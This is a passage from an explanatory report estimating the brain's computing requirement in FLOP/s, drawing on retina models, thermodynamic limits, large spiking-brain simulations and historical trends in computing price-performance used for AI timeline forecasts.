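The retina may be unrepresentative too. It changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, its cells have fewer connections, and signals pass through it mostly in one direction. Not all of these differences imply that the brain needs more computation per gram. Moravec argued that vision matters so much for survival that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Carlsmith considers its limited ability to learn the most important difference. A program that matches a fixed circuit provides little evidence about how much computation learning requires, which was also one of the least certain parts of the synapse-based estimates.

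More recent models of the retina need far more computation. Researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. In 2017 Batty and colleagues predicted about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. Carlsmith calculates that their network needs about 10^8 FLOP/s if it serves a single cell, or 10^14 for a million cells. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a three-layer network on salamander cells, and its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses. (The cells' own reliability is about 0.8.)

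The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, but most of that goes into a first layer that all the predicted cells share. The computation per cell therefore depends on how many cells the network predicts at once. A typical experiment has 5 to 15 cells, which gives about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith assumed 2,500, which gives 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for the whole retina. Scaling the two networks up to the brain by factors of a thousand to a million gives a range of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

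Carlsmith treats these results as only weak evidence that the brain's computing requirement is high. Nobody had yet looked for the smallest network that would predict the spikes adequately, and he was unsure how either network would scale to a whole retina. He also noted that an image classifier could label much larger colour pictures, ten times a second, with about as much computation as the salamander network used on patches of 50 by 50 pixels. Part of the gap between these models and the 1998 estimate may arise because predicting every spike can take more computation than detecting edges.

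### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Image classifiers can serve as a comparison with human vision. EfficientNet-B2, a network from 2019, identifies the objects in a standard set of photographs about as accurately as a person and needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Some evidence suggests that such networks work a little like the visual cortex. Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained to classify images could account for 51.6% of the explainable variation in the activity of neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes.

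Carlsmith turned this into a brain estimate with two more numbers: how much larger the network would have to be to classify images as well as people really do, and what share of the brain's capacity goes into that task. Then

C = 10^10 × increase in network size ÷ share of the brain

For a low estimate he used a tenfold increase and 10% of the visual cortex, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. For a middle estimate he used a hundredfold increase and 1% of the visual cortex, which gives 10^15 to 10^16. For a high estimate he used a thousandfold increase and 1% of V1 alone, which gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

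The smaller increases have some basis. The optic nerve carries signals from about a million cells, several times the 150,000 input values of a typical classifier. A network that performed better on unfamiliar photographs needed about a hundred times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. But Carlsmith admits that he "basically just pulled" the thousandfold increase "out of thin air".

The share of the brain is harder still to justify, because the visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, the same V1 neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. When Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkeys, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in activity for only about half of them. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. That question may have no sensible answer, in which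 case even assuming a share that looks small is not cautious.

The estimate also depends on the task chosen for comparison. EfficientDet-D7, which also locates each object in the image, needs about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. For these reasons, Carlsmith gives comparisons with the visual cortex less weight than his synapse-based range of 10^13 to 10^17. He treats them only as weak evidence that the range is not far too low.

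In 2005 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 calculations per second from a program that located sounds, and at 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared speech recognition and translation programs with the share of the brain that he thought did the same work. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". All of these figures depend on a guess about how much of the brain a task occupies.

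### How many bits 20 watts can erase

Energy offers a limit that does not require knowing what any part of the brain is for. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Suppose it sets a memory cell to 0 regardless of what the cell held before. The cell could have been in either of two states, and now it can be in only one. Its entropy, which measures the number of arrangements a system could be in, has therefore fallen. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much, and this requires heat. For one bit the minimum is

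E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, can therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 because it uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules as the minimum energy at body temperature, which is less than half the correct figure.

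The real limit is probably somewhat lower than 7 × 10^21, because some estimates of the brain's power use are nearer 10 watts and perhaps 40% of its energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins. The formula is also a simplification. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, told Carlsmith that Landauer's original version covers a simple case and that a rigorous calculation for the brain would be a large research project.

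### From erased bits to FLOP/s

If the brain did ordinary computer arithmetic, multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result would erase at least 8 bits, so the limit would be about 10^21 FLOP/s. Digital circuits also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites a figure of 512 erased bits for an efficient 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

But the brain may not do arithmetic in this way, and a computation can be hard without erasing anything. Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes many FLOP but doesn't have to erase any information, because multiplying the factors gives back the original number. In principle, a computer can do any calculation in steps that can be reversed to recover the inputs. This takes somewhat more memory and time, but no step has to release a minimum amount of heat.

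A limit on FLOP/s therefore needs two further assumptions. The first is that each basic useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or gives off at least as much heat as erasing one would. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what that operation contributes. If both hold on average, matching the brain takes at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel thought both assumptions likely. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of throwing information away. The brain has to reduce the trillions of photons that reach the eye to a simple answer, such as which way to dodge a flying rock. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was less sure that erasing information is the natural way to compute. He argued that if reversible mechanisms had been available to evolution, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who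 works on reversible computers, thought that some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computing, but he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to build.

The evidence about the heat neurons give off is more persuasive. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, releases about 25 kT, some 36 times the minimum for erasing a bit. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the upper limit at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

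Carlsmith acknowledges that this argument hardly uses Landauer's principle. It relies on the observation that the brain's known mechanisms are wasteful and on a judgement about how much computing each one does. He still thinks a requirement above 7 × 10^21 is very unlikely, partly because several experts were confident of this and partly because most other methods give lower figures.

How close the brain comes to the physical minimum for energy use depends on what one assumes it computes. Sandberg tried two assumptions. If each synapse does as much work as a compartment in the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley ion-channel model described earlier, it performs the equivalent of 1.2 million FLOP per second. That is within a factor of 17 of his limit on erasures per synapse, or about 7 after correcting the minimum energy. If instead each spike discards a single bit, as one simple neuron model suggests,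 the brain uses about 10^11 times more energy than the minimum.

The same dispute continues online. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to the blogger jacob_cannel, who had disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from thermodynamic limits. The blogger argued that a synapse multiplies and adds continuous signals, and that this takes far more energy than flipping a switch, even in an ideal device.

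The limit is well above most estimates of the brain requirement, so it rules out few of them. The exceptions are the molecular figures, such as the roadmap's 10^25 FLOP/s for simulating metabolism, which is over a thousand times the limit. Both numbers can still be correct, because the roadmap's figure is for predicting the brain's chemistry, not for doing its tasks.

### Merkle's estimate from the cost of a nerve signal

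In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the brain's energy supply differently, dividing it by the energy of a real nerve signal. He thought neither MIPS nor megaflops suited the brain and proposed counting synapse operations instead. Many axons have an insulating sheath with regular gaps called nodes of Ranvier, and a spike travels by jumping from gap to gap. According to Sandberg's summary, Merkle took 5 × 10^-15 joules as the energy of one jump and 10 watts as the usable power, which allows 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. He judged this roughly equal to the number of synaptic operations and gave a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

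One jump uses about 1.7 million times as much energy as erasing a bit at the Landauer minimum, which is why this estimate is so much lower than the theoretical limit. The estimate's weak point is the 10-watt figure. Sandberg cites Peter Lennie's finding that spiking accounts for only about 13% of the brain's energy use, or 2.6 watts out of 20. Using 2.6 watts gives about 5 × 10^14 jumps per second, which is within the previous section's range of 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic spikes per second. The two results are not fully independent, though, because Lennie's energy calculations also support the low firing rates used to get that range.

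### How fast the brain moves information

A few researchers have estimated the brain's computing power from its internal communication. The traversed-edges measure mentioned earlier comes from a supercomputer test in which the machine searches a large random network, moving outwards from one point to its neighbours and then to theirs. Its score is the number of connecting lines, or edges, it follows per second. AI Impacts found that eight supercomputers all scored between one and two billion edges per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. It used the median ratio of 1.9 billion to convert its count of the brain's synaptic spikes into the FLOP/s figure given earlier.

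The eight machines give similar figures, but all were top supercomputers. Christiano noted that the balance between communication and arithmetic has changed over time, and that graphics chips do more arithmetic per byte moved than older processors did. A sample of newer chips could therefore give a higher estimate for the brain.

Christiano also suggested comparing the brain with a single chip. He estimated that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The 2017 V100 graphics chip moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If evolution and engineers struck a similar balance between communication and arithmetic, the brain should do no more arithmetic than the V100, which means at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

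Comparing memory gives a much higher estimate. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, while a V100 holds 3 × 10^10. Matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Estimates based on the same chip therefore differ by a factor of at least 3,000, depending on which resource is compared.

Moravec used memory to support his estimate of 10^8 MIPS. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so a brain with 10^8 megabytes in its synapses would match that estimate. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, the V100 has several thousand times less memory than this ratio predicts. Moravec himself explained that the ratio reflected what customers of the time wanted to buy, so it is poor evidence about brains.

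### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main figures from this section and the previous one. Some authors counted "operations" or "calculations" rather than FLOP/s, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Author | Year | Method | Operations or FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 |
| Merkle | 1989 | Energy cost of nerve signals | 10^13 to 10^16 |
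| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Synapse count, upper bound | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Synapse count | 2 × 10^16 |
| Thagard | 2002 | Protein count | 10^21 or 10^23 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Models of hearing and the cerebellum | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Simulation, from spiking network to metabolome | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| AI Impacts | 2015 | Traversed edges | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
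| Drexler | 2019 | Speech and translation programs | Below 10^15 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Synapses, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Landauer limit, one erased bit per FLOP | At most 7 × 10^21 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 2025 | Simplified mouse simulation, scaled here to a human | 10^17 |

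Carlsmith thinks that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could probably match the brain's performance on tasks if someone wrote suitable programs for it. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgements by a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts. Using the higher figure instead of the lower one delays a forecast by about 35 years, at the opening example's rate of a tenfold increase every 5.8 years.

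Better measurements could settle some of the disagreements behind the table, including how often the average neuron fires, how much its dendrites compute, and whether a gram of retina computes as much as a gram of cortex. Whether any of the brain's useful operations are nearly reversible is also a factual question.

Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed about the biology, because the estimates are for different goals. Moravec's 10^14 is for doing the brain's tasks by any efficient method, while the roadmap's 10^22 is for simulating the brain's electrical behaviour, so both could be right.

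Asking for a machine that works "the way the brain does" still does not produce a single FLOP/s estimate. Carlsmith gives the example of an old microprocessor running the video game *Donkey Kong*. An imitation could copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the larger units that add and compare numbers. Each version plays the game the way the original chip does, at its own level of detail, and each needs a different number of FLOP/s. For predicting when AI will arrive, he would prefer to know how much computing the first human-built systems that can do the brain's tasks will use. That amount depends on which programs engineers find, and the brain provides only indirect evidence about it.

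## Evidence from running large brain simulations

Since 2005, researchers have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. These runs provide measured computing requirements to compare with the estimates from counts, comparisons and physical limits. Nearly all the largest simulations use point neurons, which have no dendrites, and random wiring that matches brain statistics.

### What happens in one time step

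The program divides time into steps, usually of 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. The most common neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, whose voltage V follows

c × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I

where c is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, g is how easily charge leaks out, E is the resting voltage and I is the current arriving from synapses. At each step the program moves every voltage a little towards E, adds the incoming current, and checks whether the voltage has crossed the threshold. If it has, the neuron spikes and the program resets it. This takes only 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

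Delivering the spikes is harder. For each neuron that fired, the program reads the target, weight and delay of each of its synapses, then adds the weight to the target's input at the time step set by the delay. This takes about one addition per synapse, but the targets are scattered through memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. For this reason, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes spike delivery as limited mainly by memory.

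On a large machine, most spikes must also travel between processors. Feng and colleagues split their network among about 295,000 processes, each of which sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

The brain's uneven wiring slows simulations further. Some regions have far more outgoing connections than others, so processors with less work must wait for overloaded ones. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) concluded that memory and communication limit a simulation of the human brain more than arithmetic does.

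### The main runs

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the two-equation neuron model, simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 4.2 million seconds, or seven weeks. Storing the connections at 8 bytes per synapse would have required 8,000 terabytes, about 300 per processor, so the program regenerated the same random connections at every step.

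Simulations on Japan's K computer in 2013 and 2014 took the opposite approach, using a huge machine and storing the connections. Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier runs lists one by Kunkel and colleagues with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on 82,944 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer). Simulating one second of activity took 2,482 seconds. Igarashi and colleagues later simulated a second of activity in 322 seconds, with 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses on fewer nodes. They used about 22 times less machine time per synapse on the same hardware, although the networks differed in their wiring and perhaps in how often their neurons fired.

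Lu's group at Fudan University in Shanghai was the first of these to combine a human number of neurons with wiring based on brain scans. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. It ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. The paper gives averages of 1,000 inputs per neuron in most regions and 100 in the cerebellum, which imply only about 24 trillion connections, half the published total. The group may have counted each connection twice, once for each of two receptor types.

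In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse cortex in much more detail on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments and that the simulation ran at most 32 times slower than real time. He said detailed models often run thousands of times slower, even when they are much smaller.

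A group that includes researchers at Jülich in Germany has been preparing to simulate the human cortex on the supercomputer JUPITER. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) projected that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses. Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. Futurism, citing *New Scientist*, reported that the team had already demonstrated a network of 20 billion neurons on JUPITER, but the paper presents this size as an extrapolation.

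In the largest recent run, published in September 2026, Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Computation took just over 2,900 seconds, but they do not report how much brain activity that covered, so the slowdown relative to real time is unknown.

| Run | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Neuron model | Times slower than real time |
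|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | 27 processors | Point | 4.2 million |
| Kunkel and colleagues | 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes, K | Point | 2,482 |
| Igarashi and colleagues | 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 nodes, K | Point | 322 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Point | 65 to 119 |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Hundreds of compartments | 32 |
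| Feng and colleagues | 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes, LineShine | Point | Not reported |

### From hardware to FLOP/s per synapse

A smaller run by Golosio and colleagues allows a direct comparison with the counted estimates. They simulated 32 areas of macaque cortex, with 4.13 million point neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on 32 of the V100 chips described earlier. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. At 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, running it in real time would take

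32 × 10^14 × 15 = 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

of hardware, assuming that more chips would speed it up in proportion. That is about 2 million FLOP/s per synapse. Carlsmith's count for a spike crossing a synapse comes to between 0.1 and 100. Even a program that updates every synapse each millisecond, at one FLOP per update, needs only 1,000.

Scaled to the human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the macaque run implies 2 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, thousands of times the top of Carlsmith's range. Part of the gap comes from using the V100's rated speed of 10^14 FLOP/s, which the chip reaches only when it multiplies matrices of low-precision numbers. A spiking simulation does little of that. The chip is about seven times slower on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but using that speed still gives about 300,000 FLOP/s per synapse.

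Izhikevich's run gives a very different figure. It took seven weeks to simulate one second on 27 processors. If each processor did a few billion FLOP/s, which was typical in 2005, the run used several hundred FLOP per synapse for each simulated second, close to the count for updating every synapse each millisecond. Because it used so few processors and stored no connections, the program avoided most of the communication and memory traffic that slows larger machines.

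### Why achieved cost exceeds theoretical cost

The Fugaku run helps separate two causes because its actual arithmetic rate has been estimated at 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s (cited by Feng and colleagues). The nodes it used can do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, judging by the whole machine's rating of 4.42 × 10^17, so they ran at under 2% of their rated speed. At full speed, they would have finished the same arithmetic faster than real time. Feng and colleagues' own run sustained 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of its nodes' peak.

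The second cause is that the programs do more arithmetic than the counts include. At a slowdown of 32, the Fugaku figure corresponds to 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP for each second of mouse activity, or about 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. Three hundred compartments at Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP per millisecond would need only 3.6 × 10^8. Shorter time steps and more kinds of ion channel could explain some of the difference. For 86 billion neurons, the measured rate per neuron gives a total of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the corrected estimate for the roadmap's electrophysiology level. The match is partly a coincidence, since the roadmap assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron and far fewer FLOP for each.

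Much of the work also continues when few neurons are firing. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, raising the average firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes a second less than doubled the running time. Extrapolating to zero spikes suggests that about 50 of the 65 seconds the program took at 7 spikes a second did not depend on the number of spikes. The GPUs still had to update every neuron and synchronize at each step. Lowering the firing rate to Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes a second would therefore speed up this program far less than the drop in spikes suggests.

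Adding processors speeds up a simulation only up to a point. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes for their whole-brain network, from 4,608 to 18,432, they got 94% of the ideal speed-up. With a network half that size, they got only 71% at 18,432 nodes, because each processor had too little computing to do while it waited for messages.

Better software recovers some of the loss. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, and the simulated delays averaged about 76 time steps. Feng and colleagues' program uses this interval to bundle spikes into larger messages and send them while the processors are computing, which improved overall performance by 59 to 262% over standard communication routines.

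The idle hardware affects the forecast because prices per FLOP/s usually refer to peak performance. If a machine reaches only 1 or 2% of its peak, a buyer needs 50 to 100 times as much hardware as the peak figure suggests. If prices fall tenfold every 5.8 years, as in the opening example, that adds ten to twelve years to the date for a simulation of this kind. A machine that performs the brain's tasks in some other way might not need the extra hardware, since its programs could use arithmetic that suits the chips better.

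### How much memory a simulated brain needs

A network can run only if the computer has enough memory to hold it. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed about 8,000 terabytes for their spiking network, or 8 bytes for each of 10^15 synapses. The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind mounted beside the processors. LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes of memory in total, but only 1,450 are high-bandwidth.

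Real programs have often had more than 8 bytes available per synapse. The 2014 run on the K computer had about 120, and Golosio and colleagues had about 25 on Leonardo. These are upper limits on use, as the runs may not have filled the memory. At 25 bytes each, 10^15 synapses would need 25,000 terabytes, nearly twice what LineShine has, while 10^14 synapses would fit easily. Whether the largest of these machines could store the whole network therefore depends on the number of synapses, which has long been uncertain.

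Lu and colleagues ran their simulation on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, which gave them under 5 bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues point out that this simulation does not store information about individual synapses. Feng and colleagues have revived Izhikevich's method of regenerating connections when needed. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original, with a negligible effect on running time.

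Regeneration works only if the connections are random and never change. A program can recreate random connections from a starting value, but it has to store synapses that were scanned from a real brain or have changed through learning. An emulation of a particular person would need to store those details, so it would not get the reduction in memory achieved in these runs.

More detailed models need even more memory. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment has at least four changing quantities. Storing each quantity in 4 bytes, the roadmap's 10^15 compartments would need 16,000 terabytes, a little more than LineShine has. Tracking 100 substances in each of 10^16 compartments would take 4 million terabytes, about 300 times LineShine's memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the roadmap's storage estimates range from 5 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600 terabytes, to 1.12 × 10^28 bits.

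Memory has also grown more slowly than computing speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many FLOP/s as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

### Whether the networks behave like brains

The human-scale runs show that existing machines can hold a network with as many neurons as a human brain if its parts are simple, but nobody has shown that such a network behaves like a brain.

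Lu and colleagues made the most direct attempt, comparing their simulation with functional MRI scans of a team member's brain. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. With the subject at rest, the real and simulated signals had an average correlation of 0.93. But the researchers had adjusted the model's synapses to match those same scans, so the correlation mainly shows that the model is flexible enough to fit them.

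They then tried a task in which the subject rated pictures. They fitted the model's activity in one visual area to the scans and let the simulation produce the rest. The correlation between simulated and scanned activity was over 0.98 in the fitted area, but averaged 0.53 across the brain and 0.37 in the subcortex. Ratings predicted from the simulated activity correlated at 0.575 with the subject's real ratings over 30 trials. This is better evidence than the resting scans, because the researchers did not fit the other areas to the task. But it comes from one person, and a separate statistical model, trained on the subject's real brain activity, produced the predicted ratings.

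The scans also cannot show whether the full-size network was necessary. Lu and colleagues fitted the model using a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks with the same settings gave very similar signals. A cube of cortex in their scans contains about 834,000 simulated neurons on average, so many different patterns of spikes could produce the same reading.

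Feng and colleagues offer less evidence about behaviour. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI. The synapses in their model do not learn, because they considered the biological evidence too limited to set learning rules for a whole brain. The Fugaku model does not learn either. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it also lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and warned that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

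A much smaller simulation has come closer to a real test. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, describes a model of the fruit fly brain that Shiu and colleagues built from its mapped wiring, with about 10^5 integrate-and-fire neurons and 5 × 10^7 synapses. Whole-brain fly models of this kind reproduce the known activity of some circuits, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and a single accelerator can run them. This suggests that models with simple neurons can reproduce some brain activity if their wiring comes from a real brain, though the result may not extend to mammals.

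ZAPBench, a benchmark based on larval zebrafish, is a more demanding test. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded brain activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for each of more than 70,000 neurons. No one can yet test a human-scale simulation this way because the recordings don't exist. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

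## Historical records of computing price and performance

A forecast needs the decade time D as well as the brain requirement. Forecasters estimate D from records of how fast computers ran and what they cost. Published values of D for price-performance mostly fall between 5 and 15 years. In the opening example, where a dollar had to buy 114 times as much computing as it does now, that range means a wait of 10 to 31 years.

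### Fitting a trend

Exponential growth makes a straight line when plotted as a logarithm. A forecaster therefore divides each machine's speed by its price, converts all the prices to the dollars of one year, takes logarithms, and finds the straight line that passes closest to the points. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write the growth curve as

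Y = α × e^(βt)

where Y is the quantity that grows, t is the year, α sets the starting level and β is the slope of the line. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1, the doubling time is ln 2 / β, and the decade time is ln 10 / β. For growth of 49% a year, as in the opening example, β is about 0.4.

On a logarithmic scale, a machine with twice the expected performance is as far from the trend line as one with half. On a linear scale, the newest and fastest machines would determine almost the whole fit.

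Adjusting for inflation makes a small difference. Epoch AI's series for AI chips since 2023 grows 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in current dollars, so a tenfold increase takes 5.8 years in constant dollars and 6.2 in current ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* adjusts using American consumer prices because no price index exists specifically for AI hardware. The adjusted figure shows how much computing a buyer gets for the price of a fixed amount of other goods.

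The fitting method can matter more. Epoch AI's series rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Comparing only those two quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, or a tenfold rise in nearly seven years. The 49% rate comes from a line fitted to all twelve quarters.

### The long records

The economist William Nordhaus assembled one of the longest records, covering mechanical calculators as well as computers. He rated each machine by how quickly it could add and multiply, counting seven additions for every multiplication, and gave extra credit for memory and for handling longer numbers. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, his data show almost no improvement in performance per dollar before about 1940, when electronic computers began to develop, and a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years after that. Epoch AI's table of earlier studies lists his result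 as 5.3 years. Kurzweil's 1999 data give 6.7 years.

These results are not independent. AI Impacts notes that Nordhaus built on Moravec's data, as did Koh and Magee in another long series published in 2006. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate collection by John McCallum for most of their own estimates, and they also found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Their result is better confirmation, although the collections probably include many of the same well-known computers.

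Sandberg and Bostrom calculated a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years for this figure by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and fitting a line to each. But when they fitted separate lines to 20-year periods, the times for a tenfold improvement clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because manufacturers sold many cheap home computers with weak processors.

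The bootstrap interval is narrow because it assumes that one growth rate applied throughout. It measures how precisely the data determine the average rate, not how much the rate may differ over the next 20 years. Sandberg and Bostrom sensibly used a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years per tenfold improvement for the future, which means a hundredfold improvement takes between 7 and 17 years.

Their result also depended on the type of machine and the measure of speed. When computers were grouped by price, decade times ranged from 4.3 to 7.1 years, and the cheapest class improved fastest. When they measured speed with Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a large set of linear equations, the decade time for performance per dollar rose to 7.7 years. Forecasters who want FLOP/s should probably prefer the Linpack figure to the better-known 5.6 years, although its interval is wider, at 6.5 to 9.2 years.

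### Graphics chips since 2006

Graphics chips have a shorter record, and estimates of how fast their performance per dollar has grown vary even more. Epoch AI found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 8.2 years across 470 chips released between 2006 and 2021. Tenfold growth took 6.9 years for the 26 chips that researchers had used in notable machine-learning projects, and 9.8 years for the chips that offered the best value in each month.

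Epoch AI suspected that the 26 models improved faster partly because laboratories had started buying better chips. If so, the figure of 6.9 years reflects changes in buying habits as well as in technology. Its 95% interval is also wide, from 5.1 to 10.4 years.

Earlier studies of graphics chips differed by about a factor of three on how long performance per dollar takes to grow tenfold. Bergal's 2019 study estimated 14.7 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 6.1 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI distrusted the 6.1-year figure because it came from nine data points. A 2018 study by the Median Group estimated 5.0 years, but Epoch AI found problems in its estimates, which the group later corrected.

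The series that begins in 2023 avoids one of these problems because it weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. A chip that offers excellent value but hardly sells has little effect on the average.

Average performance per dollar grew in spurts, rising only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year. The average rises mainly when buyers move to a new generation of chips, because a chip's performance per dollar changes little after launch. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 accounted for about 71% of spending in the third quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025, the company's newer GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79%, and offered 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

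Three years of data therefore contain only about one change of generation, which is not much basis for a long-term rate. A longer comparison gives the rate some support. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, equivalent to a tenfold improvement every 5.7 years.

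All these figures use purchase prices. Someone who rents chips also pays for electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, and these costs may not fall at the same rate as chip prices. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

### Arithmetic, memory and price

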